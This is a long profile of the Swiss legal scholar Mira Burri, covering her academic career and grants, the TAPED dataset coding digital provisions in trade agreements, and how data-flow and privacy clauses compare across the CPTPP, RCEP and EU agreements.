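# Mira Burri: Career and Work on Digital Trade Law

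## Education, academic posts, grants and public roles

Mira Burri is Professor of International Economic and Internet Law at the University of Lucerne in Switzerland. She specializes in digital trade law and studies how trade agreements regulate data, digital services and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI). She came to the field through European telecommunications law and the long-running debate over whether free trade should extend to film and television.

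Digital trade law is the set of international rules on trade conducted electronically and the data it needs. The oldest are the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose members owe one another a common set of trade terms. The WTO's founding agreements date from 1994, when few people had used the internet. States have written most of the newer rules into preferential trade agreements (PTAs), in which two or more states give each other better terms than they owe all WTO members. Free trade agreements are the most common kind of PTA.

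Because of data, trade negotiators now bargain over privacy and internet questions that once belonged mainly to data protection authorities and internet regulators. A hotel chain that takes bookings from abroad sends guests' names and card numbers across borders, and so does a firm that keeps its payroll on a foreign server. A trade lawyer may see a restriction on such transfers as a barrier to foreign suppliers, while a privacy lawyer sees it as protection for citizens. NRP 75's *Trade agreements*, the summary of a Swiss research project that Burri led, presents this as a dilemma, since regulating data across borders touches on state sovereignty but can also obstruct trade and slow the digital economy.

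### From Sofia to a chair in Lucerne

In the World Trade Institute's *Curriculum Vitae Mira Burri*, Burri lists a law degree from the University of Sofia (2000) and a Master of Advanced European Studies from the University of Basel (2001), both summa cum laude. Her first research post, from March to July 2002, was at the World Trade Institute, a centre of the University of Bern, on a project to draft a foreign trade act for a future Palestinian state. In August 2002 she moved to the University of Lucerne, where she was a research fellow in i-call, a unit for international communications and art law, for three years. During that time she also spent time at Oxford, in 2003 and 2004, for programmes on the internet and on media law.

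Burri took her doctorate at Bern in 2006 with a thesis on electronic communications and competition law in the European Community. The thesis won the Professor Walther Hug prize, which goes to the best doctoral theses in law in Switzerland, and was published as a book in 2007. Her subject was closely tied to trade law, because European states had recently opened their telephone monopolies to competition, partly under WTO commitments. In a 2007 article in the *Journal of World Trade*, she examined whether WTO law and European communications law were on a path of "harmony or discord".

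From 2005 to 2009 Burri was alternate leader of a Lucerne project on the legal protection of cultural diversity in digital networks. She then led projects at the World Trade Institute and completed her habilitation at Bern in 2015. The habilitation is a qualification above the doctorate in German-speaking universities. It usually requires a second major piece of research and traditionally opens the way to a professorship. It also confers the *venia docendi*, the right to teach in named fields. Burri's covers international economic law, European and international communications and media law, and internet law, which together include most of her later subjects.

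Lucerne appointed her senior lecturer in April 2016. She also became the law faculty's managing director for internationalisation. According to the World Economic Forum's *Mira Burri*, this job covers the faculty's partner universities, international programme and student exchanges.

According to her CV, Burri became an associate professor (*Extraordinariat*) in March 2021 and a full professor (*Ordinariat*) in March 2024. The World Trade Institute's *Mira Burri receives an Award by the Government Council of Lucerne* (2021) instead dates her promotion to full professor to 2021. The CV is the better source because it gives the Swiss rank for each post. The cantonal government gave her the award in September 2021 for her research and teaching.

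### The NCCR Trade Regulation

Burri moved into digital trade largely within one institution, the National Centre of Competence in Research (NCCR) on trade regulation, which was based at the World Trade Institute. NCCRs are large research programmes supported by the Swiss Confederation. The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF), the country's main public funder of research, runs the competitions for them, as Mader (2026) explains in *NCCRs are a key instrument for strengthening cutting-edge research in Switzerland*. The NCCR had issued Burri's working paper on the WTO and European communications law by 2006, well before she held a leading post.

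From September 2011 to June 2016 she led its research cluster "Governing New Technologies" and a project within the centre on digital technologies and trade governance. The budget was about CHF 250,000 a year, or some CHF 1.2 million in total, more than double the Swiss grant she won afterwards. Her partners were the Berkman Center for Internet and Society at Harvard, the Institute for Information Law in Amsterdam and the University of Zurich. Two of the three were centres for internet and information law, a field that had little to do with trade at the time.

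Burri's publications from those years reflect her change of subject. In 2012 she and the Bern trade lawyer Thomas Cottier edited *Trade Governance in the Digital Age*, which shares its title with a conference she had organised in Bern two years earlier. In her own chapter, she treated the global digital divide as a problem of "impeded access to content", whereas most discussion had been about cables and computers. In a 2013 paper she considered whether digital trade needed new multilateral rules. By 2015 she had published a long survey of the international economic law on digital trade in a leading Swiss law journal.

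From 2012 to 2015, she had a second project on how emerging powers were turning from "rule-takers" into "rule-makers" in trade. It involved the universities of Lucerne, Geneva and St. Gallen. She later returned to this theme in articles with Omar Serrano and others on India, Brazil and the international patent regime.

### Culture, media and the way to digital trade

Film and television had divided trade negotiators for decades. The United States wanted open markets for its studios, while France, Canada and others wanted to keep the quotas and subsidies that supported their own producers. The WTO's agreement on services covers audiovisual services but lets each member choose which sectors to open to foreign suppliers, and most members, including the EU, made no commitment to open this one. In 2005 UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, adopted a convention that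 affirms the right of states to support their own cultural expression, so films came under a second body of international law.

Burri's first book on the subject, which she co-edited in 2004, was about the WTO negotiations on audiovisual services. Her main early statement is a 2009 article in the *Journal of International Economic Law*, "Trade versus Culture in the Digital Environment". Its thesis, given in the subtitle, is that this is "an old conflict in need of a new definition". Quotas show why the old terms fit digital media poorly. A rule that reserves half of a channel's airtime for European work makes sense when the channel has a fixed number of hours to fill, but an on-demand catalogue has no airtime to reserve, and what people watch depends heavily on search and recommendation. Burri did not conclude that states should give up on cultural policy. She wrote about updating its tools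 for the digital age in a 2011 chapter, and looked for "new tools that work" in a 2016 article. She was highly critical of the existing tools, and the title of her article on the EU's audiovisual media directive includes the phrase "Television Without Cultural Diversity".

*Public Service Broadcasting 3.0* (2015), which grew out of her habilitation, raises a similar question about institutions. An SNSF grant of CHF 200,000, awarded to her personally, had funded the groundwork between 2009 and 2012. Much of the traditional case for publicly funded broadcasters was that frequencies were scarce and commercial stations would not fill them with everything a democracy needed. Online, the supply of content is practically endless. Burri's subtitle, *Legal Design for the Digital Present*, frames the response as redesigning the legal form of public service to fit the media people now use.

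In an article published the same year, she proposed a "public service navigator", a public body that would help people find their way through the available programmes as well as adding to them. Related papers discussed "exposure diversity", the variety of what people watch and read, which can be low even when the variety on offer is high. An objection is that somebody has to decide what people ought to come across, and a public body that steers attention needs tighter legal limits than one that only makes programmes. One of these papers treats this steering as nudging, in which an institution arranges choices without forbidding any, but that only partly answers the objection.

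The problem of classifying services connects this work to digital trade. WTO members made their commitments on services sector by sector, using a list that predates the commercial internet. Many opened computer services widely and kept audiovisual services closed. An online game with a story, music and film sequences could plausibly belong under either heading, so its classification can determine whether a state has to let foreign suppliers in. Burri and the Zurich lawyer Rolf Weber wrote a book on the problem, *The Classification of Services in the Digital Economy* (2012). Data raises the same underlying question of how much room a trade commitment leaves for a public aim, in this case privacy rather than culture.

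She has continued her earlier work. From 2020 to 2023 she took part in a European project on cultural policy and digital change, funded by the Norwegian research council, and her publications for 2026 include an encyclopedia entry on the UNESCO convention.

### The two main grants

The first large grant for research on trade and data came from the SNSF, under a national research programme on big data (NRP 75). The project, "The Governance of Big Data in Trade Agreements", ran from May 2017 to August 2021 with CHF 550,000 and combined law with political science. Burri's CV lists her as principal investigator. The University of Lucerne's *The Governance of Big Data in Trade Agreements (NRP 75)* also lists Manfred Elsig, a Bern specialist in international relations, as co-leader. Rodrigo Polanco was the postdoctoral fellow, and Rahel Schär and Sebastian Klotz the doctoral fellows.

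According to NRP 75, the team set out to map the rules on data in trade agreements and to trace how particular solutions, and the political forces behind them, had changed over time. It also wanted to establish how far treaties limit a state's domestic policy choices, and how policymakers could use trade law better. Its more practical questions included whether big data needs different treatment from ordinary data and whether trade agreements should have their own privacy rules. The main products were TAPED, a public dataset of digital provisions in trade agreements, and the edited volume *Big Data and Global Trade Law* (2021). According to the project summary, the team's initial guess that trade law would become a major venue for governing data proved correct. The treaty counts in the dataset are better evidence for this than the project's assessment of itself.

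Burri's second grant was larger and more prestigious. The European Research Council (ERC) gave her a Consolidator Grant, which is meant for researchers who already work independently, for a project called "Trade Law 4.0". Her CV lists the award as EUR 1,600,975 for September 2021 to August 2026. It was the first ERC grant won by anyone at the University of Lucerne, according to the university's announcement, *EU funding for research in digital trade law*. The amount was somewhat below that round's average of about EUR 2 million, based on EUR 655 million for 327 projects. Her earlier application for an ERC Starting Grant, in 2012, had got as far as the second stage.

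The name is a complaint about the state of the law. Industry has reached version 4.0, in the project's phrase, while trade rules are "grounded at 1.0". The University of Lucerne's *Trade Law 4.0* sets out three aims:

- to understand what digital change does to trade law and the reverse, through an analysis of all the trade rules that matter for data;
- to map the legal mechanisms that reconcile economic aims with other ones, above all data protection but also values such as freedom of speech;
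- to propose a design for trade law that can last while technology keeps changing.

The third aim is the most ambitious because a design meant to outlast the technology can only be tested over time, while the first two aims involve describing and comparing existing treaties. When she won the grant, Burri spoke of "the potential as well as the limitations of trade law".

María Vásquez Callo-Müller joined the project as a postdoctoral fellow, with Kholofelo Kugler and Anja Mesmer as doctoral fellows. All three became Burri's co-authors. By August 2024 the team had published more than 20 articles and chapters, according to an interim report in *Trade Law for the Data-Driven Economy*, the European Commission's CORDIS record of the project. The team had also widened its subject to include the links between digital trade law, human rights and inequality, as well as digital economy agreements (DEAs),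 which are treaties or additions to treaties devoted to digital matters. It planned closer work on AI for the remaining two years of the grant period, which has now ended. In 2024 the university gave Burri its Open Science Award for the work on TAPED. The prize is for researchers who make their data and methods freely available.

### Public roles

Burri has sat on the SNSF's Research Council since 1 January 2022, and the membership list in SNSF (2025) shows her as elected until 31 March 2029. The council is the foundation's central scientific body, and it shapes funding policy and oversees the quality of evaluation (SNSF, *Call for new members of the Research Council*). Burri belongs to its committees for long-term research and infrastructures and for thematic and solution-oriented research. From 2023 to 2025 she was vice-president of the division for research programmes. Her CV also lists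 her as chair for two NCCRs, so she now helps to supervise the kind of centre that funded her own work in Bern.

Her role at UNESCO has very probably ended, although her 2025 CV still has it as current. She lists herself there as a member, since 2023, of the Reflection Group on the Diversity of Cultural Expressions in the Digital Environment. UNESCO formed this group of 18 independent experts to advise the parties to the 2005 convention, and it first met in Québec City in May 2024. According to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Quebec are co-organizing the first meeting of the UNESCO Group* (2024), the experts had until February 2025 to report on four themes:

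- the range of languages in online culture;
- how easily people can find local and national content;
- the transparency of platforms;
- the effect of AI on the cultural industries.

Their recommendations became public in December 2024. The first was to add a protocol on the digital environment to the convention, according to *Recommendations of the Reflection Group on the diversity of cultural expressions* (Canadian Coalition for the Diversity of Cultural Expressions [CDCE], 2025). In June 2025 the parties agreed to study the idea. They will consider the results in 2027, and the CDCE (2025) thinks a protocol could follow as early as 2029. Burri had worked on a similar subject before. With Guèvremont, Bernier and colleagues (2013), she co-wrote *Implementation of the Convention on the Protection and Promotion of the Diversity*, a report to the convention's governing committee on what the digital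 age required of the convention.

Burri has been on the steering committee of the World Economic Forum's Digital Economy Agreement Leadership (DEAL) group since 2022. The Forum's *Digital Trade* explains that the group brings together regulators from digital economy agreements and from other negotiations, including those at the WTO and on the African continental free trade area. The group cannot make rules, but it is useful because officials can compare what they have agreed. Since 2024 Burri has also led work on a depository for the group, funded by the Forum and carried out with the European University Institute. Her CV lists both roles as current in 2025. She was still co-writing policy briefs with the Forum in April 2026, so she is probably still involved.

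Advisory work is harder to date because it often has no formal term. The University of Lucerne's profile *Prof. Dr. Mira Burri*, which lists publications up to 2026, says she advises the European Free Trade Association (EFTA), which negotiates trade agreements as a group for Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland. It also says she advised the European Parliament on cultural diversity in the past. The Parliament cannot draft trade agreements, but the EU needs its consent to conclude them, and in 2017 Burri wrote a study for it on disruptive technologies and EU trade policy. The World Trade Institute's *Professor Mira Burri* also lists the WTO, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations and SECO, the Swiss ministry office that handles trade, among the bodies she advises. Several of these bodies negotiate or administer the kinds of agreement she studies. Advising them gives her a close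 view of how officials use such texts, but it is also a reason to keep her advisory work in mind when reading her assessments of their treaties.

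## The TAPED dataset of digital provisions in trade agreements

TAPED, short for Trade Agreement Provisions on Electronic Commerce and Data, is a spreadsheet in which Burri's team codes the digital provisions of trade agreements. The team answers up to 130 questions about each agreement, such as whether the treaty limits data localisation (legal requirements to store or process data inside a country). The World Bank's database of deep trade agreements, a common source for economists, has no comprehensive record of digital provisions, as Sisto and van der Marel point out in *The Trade Effects of AI Provisions in PTAs* (2025).

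Burri and Polanco (2020) introduced the dataset in *Digital Trade Provisions in Preferential Trade Agreements*. On the project page, *TAPED*, Burri and María Vásquez Callo-Müller describe Rodrigo Polanco and Rahel Schär as instrumental in creating the dataset. Vásquez Callo-Müller has been a co-author since the 2022 versions. Anja Mesmer, Kholofelo Kugler and the research assistant Kristin Jung also work on it. Anyone may reuse the data for non-commercial purposes if they credit the source and share the result on the same terms.

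### From treaty text to code

The team collects treaty texts from government websites and public databases, including those of the WTO, the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank. *Codebook TAPED* (Burri and Vásquez Callo-Müller, 2025) sets out the rules for coding them. The team lists all the PTAs it can find since 2000, with or without digital content, so that users can work out what share of treaties deals with digital trade. The dataset includes digital economy agreements but excludes non-binding arrangements, such as "digital partnerships", and agreements with no preferential trade component. If a government has not yet published a treaty's text, the team lists the treaty without coding it.

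The questions fall into five areas:

- e-commerce and digital trade, which ranges from customs duties on downloads to electronic signatures, spam and source code;
- data, including privacy, data flows and data localisation;
- "new data economy issues", such as digital identities, financial technology and AI;
- cross-cutting matters, mainly exceptions and exclusions;
- intellectual property.

Coders search the whole treaty, because a rule on data may appear in the chapter on financial services or telecommunications. For most questions they enter 0 if the treaty has no such provision, 1 if it has a soft commitment and 2 if it has a hard one. "Shall" and "must" normally signal a hard commitment, while "promote" and "recognize the importance" signal a soft one. Promises to cooperate count as soft unless the treaty spells out an obligation with a specific framework and time. For yes-or-no questions,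 1 means "yes" rather than a soft commitment, so adding up columns without checking the codebook gives meaningless totals.

In some treaties, states acknowledge that the free flow of information matters for trade and say they "shall endeavor to refrain from imposing or maintaining unnecessary barriers" to it. The coder records this clause under item 2.2.1 if it is in the digital trade chapter, or under item 2.3.1 if it is elsewhere in the treaty. A 0 would mean that the treaty has no such provision. The coder enters 1 because "shall" looks binding, but "endeavor" only requires states to try.

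The other clause comes from the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), which eleven Pacific countries signed in 2018. It states that "Each Party shall allow the cross-border transfer of information" for business purposes. No second verb weakens the duty, so the code is 2. The coder also enters 1, for "yes", under a separate question on exceptions, because the CPTPP lets states restrict transfers for legitimate public policy reasons. The agreement's ban on data localisation is in a different article and is coded separately.

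Rules this simple should give consistent results on most clauses. However, Burri and Vásquez Callo-Müller do not report testing how often two coders agree, which would be useful for the harder questions, such as whether a treaty "balances" copyright.

The team records separately whether a state can take a breach to dispute settlement. Its scale began with a typology by the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, who consider law harder the more it is obligatory, precise and delegated to a third party that can interpret and enforce it. Burri and Vásquez Callo-Müller drop delegation, reasoning that a rule can bind a state even if nobody can bring a case about it. The Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP), which China, Japan and 13 other Asia-Pacific countries signed in 2020, is an example. Its parties "shall not prevent" business transfers of data, but the treaty's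 dispute settlement system does not currently cover its e-commerce chapter.

The codebook is not quite consistent on this point, because it defines a soft commitment partly by other states' inability to bring a claim over it. The dispute settlement column is therefore a better guide to enforceability than the label "hard". In *The Evolution of Digital Trade Law*, Burri, Vásquez Callo-Müller and Kugler (2024) found that dispute settlement applied to the digital trade rules in only 28 of the 49 PTAs they counted as signed or concluded between January 2020 and November 2023. They describe this as less than half, but it is 57%.

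### How the dataset grew

Burri, Vásquez Callo-Müller and Kugler put the original number of questions at 90, though an early project page (University of Lucerne, *TAPED*) lists 84. The number grew as negotiators took up new subjects. The 2023 release added items on exceptions to data flow clauses (University of Lucerne, *Updated TAPED Dataset Published Today!*), and the 2024 release added the "right to regulate" (University of Lucerne, *Updated TAPED Dataset 2024 Released!*, 2024).

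In June 2022, the team stopped coding market access for telecommunications, financial and computer services because more specialized datasets cover them. *Codebook TAPED* (Burri, Vasquez and Polanco, 2022) still included a "mixed" grade between soft and hard, which the team later merged into soft. Soft counts from the early versions are therefore not comparable with later ones.

| Version | Agreements | Questions | Source |
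|---|---|---|---|
| Early project page | more than 340 | 84 | University of Lucerne |
| January 2022 | not given | 105 | Burri and colleagues |
| November 2022 | 384 | 116 | University of Lucerne |
| November 2023 | 430 | 124 | University of Lucerne |
| November 2024 | 465 | 130 | University of Lucerne |
| September 2025 | 477 | 130 | Burri and Vásquez Callo-Müller |
| September 2026 | more than 467 | 130 | Burri and Vásquez Callo-Müller |

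The number of agreements in TAPED is a poor guide to how fast states are signing them, because part of the jump in 2023 came from older treaties that the team had previously missed. In September 2025 the dataset listed 477 PTAs, or 489 entries if accessions to existing treaties are included. Of the listed PTAs, 43 had ended or been replaced by newer ones.

The latest codebook and dataset are dated 9 September 2026. The "more than 467" on the project page that month is most likely a rounded or outdated minimum. It does not imply that the dataset shrank from 477, since 477 is also more than 467 and the team keeps expired treaties on the list.

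### What the counts show

Of the 477 PTAs in the 2025 version, 247 (52%) have provisions on e-commerce or digital trade and 149 (31%) have a dedicated chapter. In November 2023, the figures were 214 and 122 out of 432. A treaty needs only one provision to count among the 247, and the keywords that coders look for include "paperless" and "telecommunication". The number of dedicated chapters is a better measure of how many governments have negotiated seriously on the subject.

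The 2024 article has a breakdown by type of clause. In the table, the number of binding clauses is in brackets. The totals for data protection are sums of the article's figures for the two periods.

| Clause | PTAs from 2000 to 2019 | PTAs from January 2020 to November 2023 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data flows | 30 (14) | 19 (16) | 49 (30) |
| Limits on data localisation | 16 (14) | 16 (16) | 32 (30) |
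| Source code | 11 (11) | 12 (11) | 23 (22) |
| Data protection | 113 (25) | 32 (16) | 145 (41) |

A source code clause bars a state from demanding a program's source code as a condition of import, sale or use. The 2025 codebook has no newer totals for any of these clauses, so updating them requires filtering the spreadsheet.

Data flow clauses appear in only 11% of all PTAs, but the proportion with one rose from 8% before 2020 to 39% among newer treaties, and most of the recent clauses are binding. Data protection clauses, by contrast, are common but usually soft. Limits on data localisation are rarer than data flow clauses and almost always hard. Burri, Vásquez Callo-Müller and Kugler find the contrast between data flow and data localisation clauses interesting because the two are closely linked. The difference may arise because a state can easily promise to "endeavor" to let data move,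 whereas a rule against forcing firms to use local servers is more naturally written as a prohibition.

TAPED is good evidence of what governments are willing to write into trade agreements, but much weaker evidence of how far they have bound themselves. Under its codebook, the data flow clauses of RCEP and the CPTPP both get a 2 for the obligation and a 1 for the existence of exceptions. But a footnote in RCEP lets each state decide for itself whether a restriction is necessary for its public policy aim. The yes-or-no code for exceptions doesn't capture that difference, which may matter more than the clause's choice of verb.

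The dataset does not measure compliance, because the team codes treaties and not national laws. China has accepted RCEP's clause against data localisation, yet its Cybersecurity Law requires operators of critical infrastructure to store personal data in the country. Whether the clause's exceptions cover that law is a legal question, and readers cannot answer it from a code of 2. Conversely, two states that already let data move freely can sign a hard clause without changing anything. Each treaty also counts once, so RCEP, with its 15 members, has the same weight as an agreement between two small economies.

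### The AI item and the effect on trade

Item 3.5 records whether a treaty has a provision on AI, either as a separate article or within a clause on cooperation or emerging technologies. The team codes it only for agreements signed after 2021, so a missing code for an older treaty does not mean that the treaty has no AI provision. Read literally, the cut-off excludes the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA), a 2020 agreement between Chile, New Zealand and Singapore that has an article on AI. Anyone counting AI clauses should check how the spreadsheet treats it.

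The codebook gives no total for AI clauses. Burri, Vásquez Callo-Müller and Kugler found that most provisions on new data economy issues, including AI, are in digital economy agreements, although a few ordinary trade agreements, such as the one between New Zealand and the United Kingdom, also cover AI. They noted that none of the AI provisions up to November 2023 referred to human rights.

Sisto and van der Marel used TAPED to study whether such rules increase trade, and whether soft ones do so as effectively as hard ones. Their category of "AI-related" provisions is much wider than item 3.5. Its 22 types include customs duties on electronic transmissions, data protection, data flows and trade secrets because, they argue, AI depends on all of these. They found 537 such provisions in 137 PTAs, and 60% of the provisions were hard. The group that contains the AI item also covers subjects such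 as competition policy and open government data, and 51 of its 64 provisions were soft.

For each pair of countries, they scored the depth of these provisions from 0 to 1, separately for hard and soft ones. They defined AI-intensive sectors as those where the share of European firms using at least one AI technology was at or above the median in 2021. They then used a standard gravity model of trade to estimate whether exports in those sectors between 2000 and 2020 grew more between countries as their agreements became deeper. The model controls for anything that affects all of a country's exports or imports in a given year, for lasting features of each pair such as distance, and for a steady trend in each pair's trade.

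Deep hard provisions are associated with an estimated 13% more trade in these sectors, and deep soft provisions with about 12% more. The estimate for hard provisions adds the coefficient for depth (0.150) to the coefficient for having an agreement at all (−0.026), and exp(0.150 − 0.026) − 1 is 13.2%. Depth runs from 0 to 1, so this is the effect for a treaty with the maximum depth, and a typical treaty would have a smaller one. Hard provisions seemed to matter most on customs duties and data protection, and soft ones on data flows and newer issues such as data sharing.

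If soft clauses really do almost as much for trade as hard ones, negotiators have less reason to fight over "shall". But the evidence is thin:

- Both main results are significant only at the 10% level. They hold when the authors use data at four-year intervals, but disappear when they add earlier values of the depth measure to test for delayed effects.
- The authors also ran a placebo test, checking whether provisions appear to affect trade four years before they exist. They report no such effect. Yet the result for hard provisions has a p-value of 0.096, which would count as significant by the 10% standard they apply to their main finding.
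- Treaties with many hard provisions tend to have many soft ones too, so it is difficult to tell their effects apart.
- The authors treat "hard" as meaning enforceable through dispute settlement, which is precisely what TAPED codes separately.

More fundamentally, the study cannot measure the effect of clauses that mention AI, because its trade data end in 2020 and the team codes item 3.5 only for agreements signed after 2021. In *E-Commerce Provisions and Free Trade Agreements*, Guimbard and Umana-Dajud (2026) still call the effect of digital provisions more broadly on trade an open question. They built their own dataset of 76 agreements with e-commerce provisions by applying text analysis and machine learning to 449 treaty texts, rather than using TAPED's hand coding.

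### Who makes the rules

Khorana and Mahate (2026), in *Rule-Makers, Rule-Takers, and Domestic Regulatory Space*, asked which countries lead in writing rules relevant to AI. They studied 16 agreements that bind 50 countries, and used TAPED only to check and refine their own coding. They did not use the AI item either. They scored provisions on data privacy, data flows, open government data, the location of computing facilities and domestic data infrastructure. On each of these five subjects, they gave a treaty up to five points each for how prominent the provision is in the text, where it appears and how binding it is, for a maximum of 75.

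The average agreement scored 30. All 16 covered data flows and 12 covered privacy, but only four covered open government data and one covered data infrastructure. Khorana and Mahate added up each country's scores from 2016 to 2024 and labelled countries "rule-makers" if they were in the top quarter for both total score and its rate of growth. They conclude that a small group of countries, mainly in Europe and the "Anglo-Pacific", sets the templates that most others adopt.

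This is plausible, but the Anglo-Pacific group has more binding provisions partly because of how they chose its members. They put Australia, Japan, New Zealand and Singapore in that group, rather than with the other RCEP members, because those four have more binding provisions in their other agreements. A high score also shows only that a country has signed many strong agreements, not that it drafted them.

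Their scale is finer than TAPED's, but they apply it inconsistently. Under their rules, "shall endeavour" scores four out of five for commitment, whereas TAPED would code it as soft. But they score it two, as encouragement, in the agreement between Canada and the EU, and five, as a full obligation, in DEPA's clause on open government data. TAPED's two grades capture less detail but leave less room for such inconsistency.

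The differences are greatest for the agreements that Singapore has led. Burri, Vásquez Callo-Müller and Kugler examined five digital economy agreements, four of them with Singapore as a party, and found that all five ban data localisation and commit the parties not to prohibit data flows. Khorana and Mahate have no entry on the location of computing facilities for any of Singapore's four. They also class the data flow clause in DEPA as a mere recognition and the one in the Australia–Singapore agreement as a promise to "endeavour". The text of the Australia–Singapore agreement supports Burri's team, since it bars both countries from prohibiting or restricting data transfers for business. Correcting these entries would probably move Singapore up the ranking.

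To establish who makes the rules, researchers would need to trace whose wording later treaties copied. TAPED once included questions about whether a treaty resembled American or European agreements, but the team stopped coding them after 2020 because newer agreements had begun to converge.

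## Legal analysis of data flows, privacy and the right to regulate

TAPED records whether a treaty has a binding data flow clause. In her legal articles, Burri examines how such a clause applies to a national law that restricts data transfers to protect privacy or serve another public aim. The outcome depends more on the exceptions, footnotes and neighbouring articles than on the commitment itself.

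*Interfacing Privacy and Trade* (Burri 2021) traces the conflict between privacy law and trade law to their separate development after the Second World War. Privacy law gives individuals rights against the state, while trade law was meant to secure peace by regulating economic relations. The 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade does not mention privacy, and most free trade agreements did not address it until recently. In the late 1970s and 1980s, computers and satellites made it easy to send information abroad, and some governments began to worry that barriers to these flows would hurt business. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members were mostly rich countries, responded with privacy guidelines in 1980. The guidelines were non-binding and loose enough for the EU and the United States to take different approaches. The EU came to treat data protection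 as a fundamental right, whereas American protection is weaker and patchier.

More now depends on both cross-border data flows and privacy protection. Burri (2023) explains in *The Impact of Digitalization on Global Trade Law* that apps, cloud computing and outsourced services would not work if data could not cross borders. Large datasets also weaken some of the usual tools of privacy law. Companies can remove names from a dataset, but combining it with other datasets may identify the same people again. This matters for treaties too, because some give special treatment only to laws on personal data, and it is getting harder to say which data are personal.

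### One privacy rule under three models

Suppose a country forbids companies to send residents' personal data abroad unless the government has approved the destination's privacy law or the company has adopted approved safeguards, such as standard contract terms. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) works roughly like this. A foreign fitness-app company wants to process its users' data at home, but its home country's privacy law has not been approved and the company finds the contract terms too costly. The company's home government complains that the rule breaches a trade agreement.

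Under the CPTPP, the rule starts out in breach, because the duty in Article 14.11 to allow business transfers covers personal information. The country then has to justify the restriction. Burri, in *Digital Trade: New Design Elements in Preferential Trade Agreements*, sets out the conditions:

- the restriction must serve a "legitimate public policy objective";
- it must not amount to arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination, or to a disguised restriction on trade;
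- it must not restrict transfers more than the objective requires.

Privacy would almost certainly count as a legitimate objective, but the other conditions are harder to meet. The complaining government could point to a country that has a similar privacy law and did get approval. It could also argue that a lighter rule, such as holding the company responsible for whatever happens to the data abroad, would protect users just as well.

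The test resembles the general exceptions in the WTO's agreements on goods and services, which Burri describes as extremely hard to satisfy. But the WTO agreements list the aims that can justify a restriction, and the CPTPP does not. It also omits the WTO wording that limits the discrimination test to countries "where like conditions prevail". Burri therefore considers the exception's scope unclear. A government can invoke any aim, but it cannot know in advance whether a tribunal will accept it.

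The CPTPP's article on privacy does not help the country much. Parties must have a legal framework to protect personal information, but a footnote lets them comply by enforcing companies' voluntary undertakings. The complaining government could therefore argue that it already meets the treaty's privacy standard and that refusing it approval is excessive. Burri reads these provisions as putting trade ahead of privacy.

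The 2018 agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA) uses a similar test but adds a footnote, under which a restriction fails if it treats transfers differently "solely on the basis that they are cross-border" and so puts foreign suppliers at a competitive disadvantage. This creates a difficulty for any rule on data exports. The best reply for a country defending such a rule would be that it depends on how well the destination protects data, rather than on whether the data crosses a border.

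RCEP also requires its members to let business data move, but it gives a country that restricts data flows a much stronger defence. The country imposing the restriction decides whether it is necessary, so a complaining government cannot argue that a lighter rule would have been enough. A country can also take any measure it considers necessary for its essential security, and the other parties may not dispute it. Burri calls this a self-judging mechanism and concludes that countries like China and Vietnam can control data flows "without further justification".

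That reading of the text goes slightly too far. RCEP's public policy exception still rules out arbitrary discrimination and disguised restrictions, so the argument about the approved country with a similar law would still be available. In practice Burri is right, because no tribunal could hear that argument while the e-commerce chapter remains outside dispute settlement.

The EU took a different route in its 2020 Trade and Cooperation Agreement with the United Kingdom, which Irion and Burri (2024) analyse in *Digital Trade*, a handbook chapter. Article 201 contains no general promise of free data flows. Instead it bans four kinds of restriction:

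- requiring companies to use local computing facilities;
- requiring them to store or process data locally;
- prohibiting storage or processing in the other party's territory;
- allowing transfers only if companies use local facilities or keep data in the country.

The example rule could count as prohibiting processing in the other party's territory. Article 202(2) would still protect it if it aims to protect personal data and privacy, and if the country's law provides ways to transfer data under "conditions of general application", meaning objective conditions that apply to companies in general. The example rule meets both requirements, because any company can adopt the standard contract terms. The country does not have to show that no less restrictive rule was available.

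A total ban on exporting personal data would fail this test, and so would an order against a single company. The country would then have to rely on the agreement's security or general exceptions, and the general exceptions do require the least trade-restrictive measure. Irion and Burri compare Article 202(2) to the clauses that protect financial regulation in trade agreements, and call it "a very robust design" by the standards of trade law.

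| | CPTPP | RCEP | EU–UK agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic obligation | Allow business transfers | Do not prevent business transfers | Avoid four kinds of restriction |
| Aims that justify a restriction | Any legitimate public policy objective | The same, plus essential security | Protection of personal data and privacy |
| Must the restriction be necessary? | Yes | The state decides for itself | No |
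| Other conditions | No arbitrary discrimination or disguised restriction | The same, except for security measures | The law must offer generally available ways to transfer data |
| Likely outcome for the example rule | Uncertain | It stands, as no tribunal can review it | It stands |

The EU's 2023 agreement with New Zealand is more generous still. Each party may adopt the safeguards "it deems appropriate" for personal data, and the clause requires no transfer instruments. Burri's chapter on design elements attributes this wording to the UK agreement as well, but the UK text quoted in the handbook is different. This affects her argument that the EU's exceptions are "subjective", unlike the CPTPP's objective necessity test. That description fits the New Zealand agreement, but a tribunal could check whether a country meets the conditions in the UK one.

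### The right to regulate

Recent EU agreements also reaffirm each party's "right to regulate". *The Australia-EU FTA Data Flows Obligations and Exceptions* (2026) quotes the newest version, which lists aims such as health, safety and the environment. Burri (2025), in *Human Rights Implications of Digital Trade Law*, calls the equivalent clause in the New Zealand agreement a "broad carve-out". Her chapter with Irion is more cautious and more convincing. It treats such language as declaratory, so a state exercising that right must still rely on the agreement's exceptions.

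In New Zealand, the Waitangi Tribunal, which hears Māori claims against the Crown, found in 2021 that the CPTPP could restrict future measures to protect Māori governance of data. The EU–New Zealand agreement mentions Māori rights, but Burri refers to its right-to-regulate clause. Irion and Burri read that clause as insufficient on its own to defend a measure.

For public aims in general, the EU has moved closer to the CPTPP. Its 2025 digital trade agreement with Singapore includes an exception for legitimate public policy objectives, and a footnote lists examples, including online safety, "safe and trustworthy artificial intelligence" and action against disinformation. Burri considers this the most detailed wording of its kind so far. The list makes a law on one of these subjects easier to defend. However, the footnote, quoted in *The EU-Singapore Digital Trade Agreement* (2024), also requires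 an "objective" interpretation of the term, which leaves less to the state's own judgement than the New Zealand clause on personal data does.

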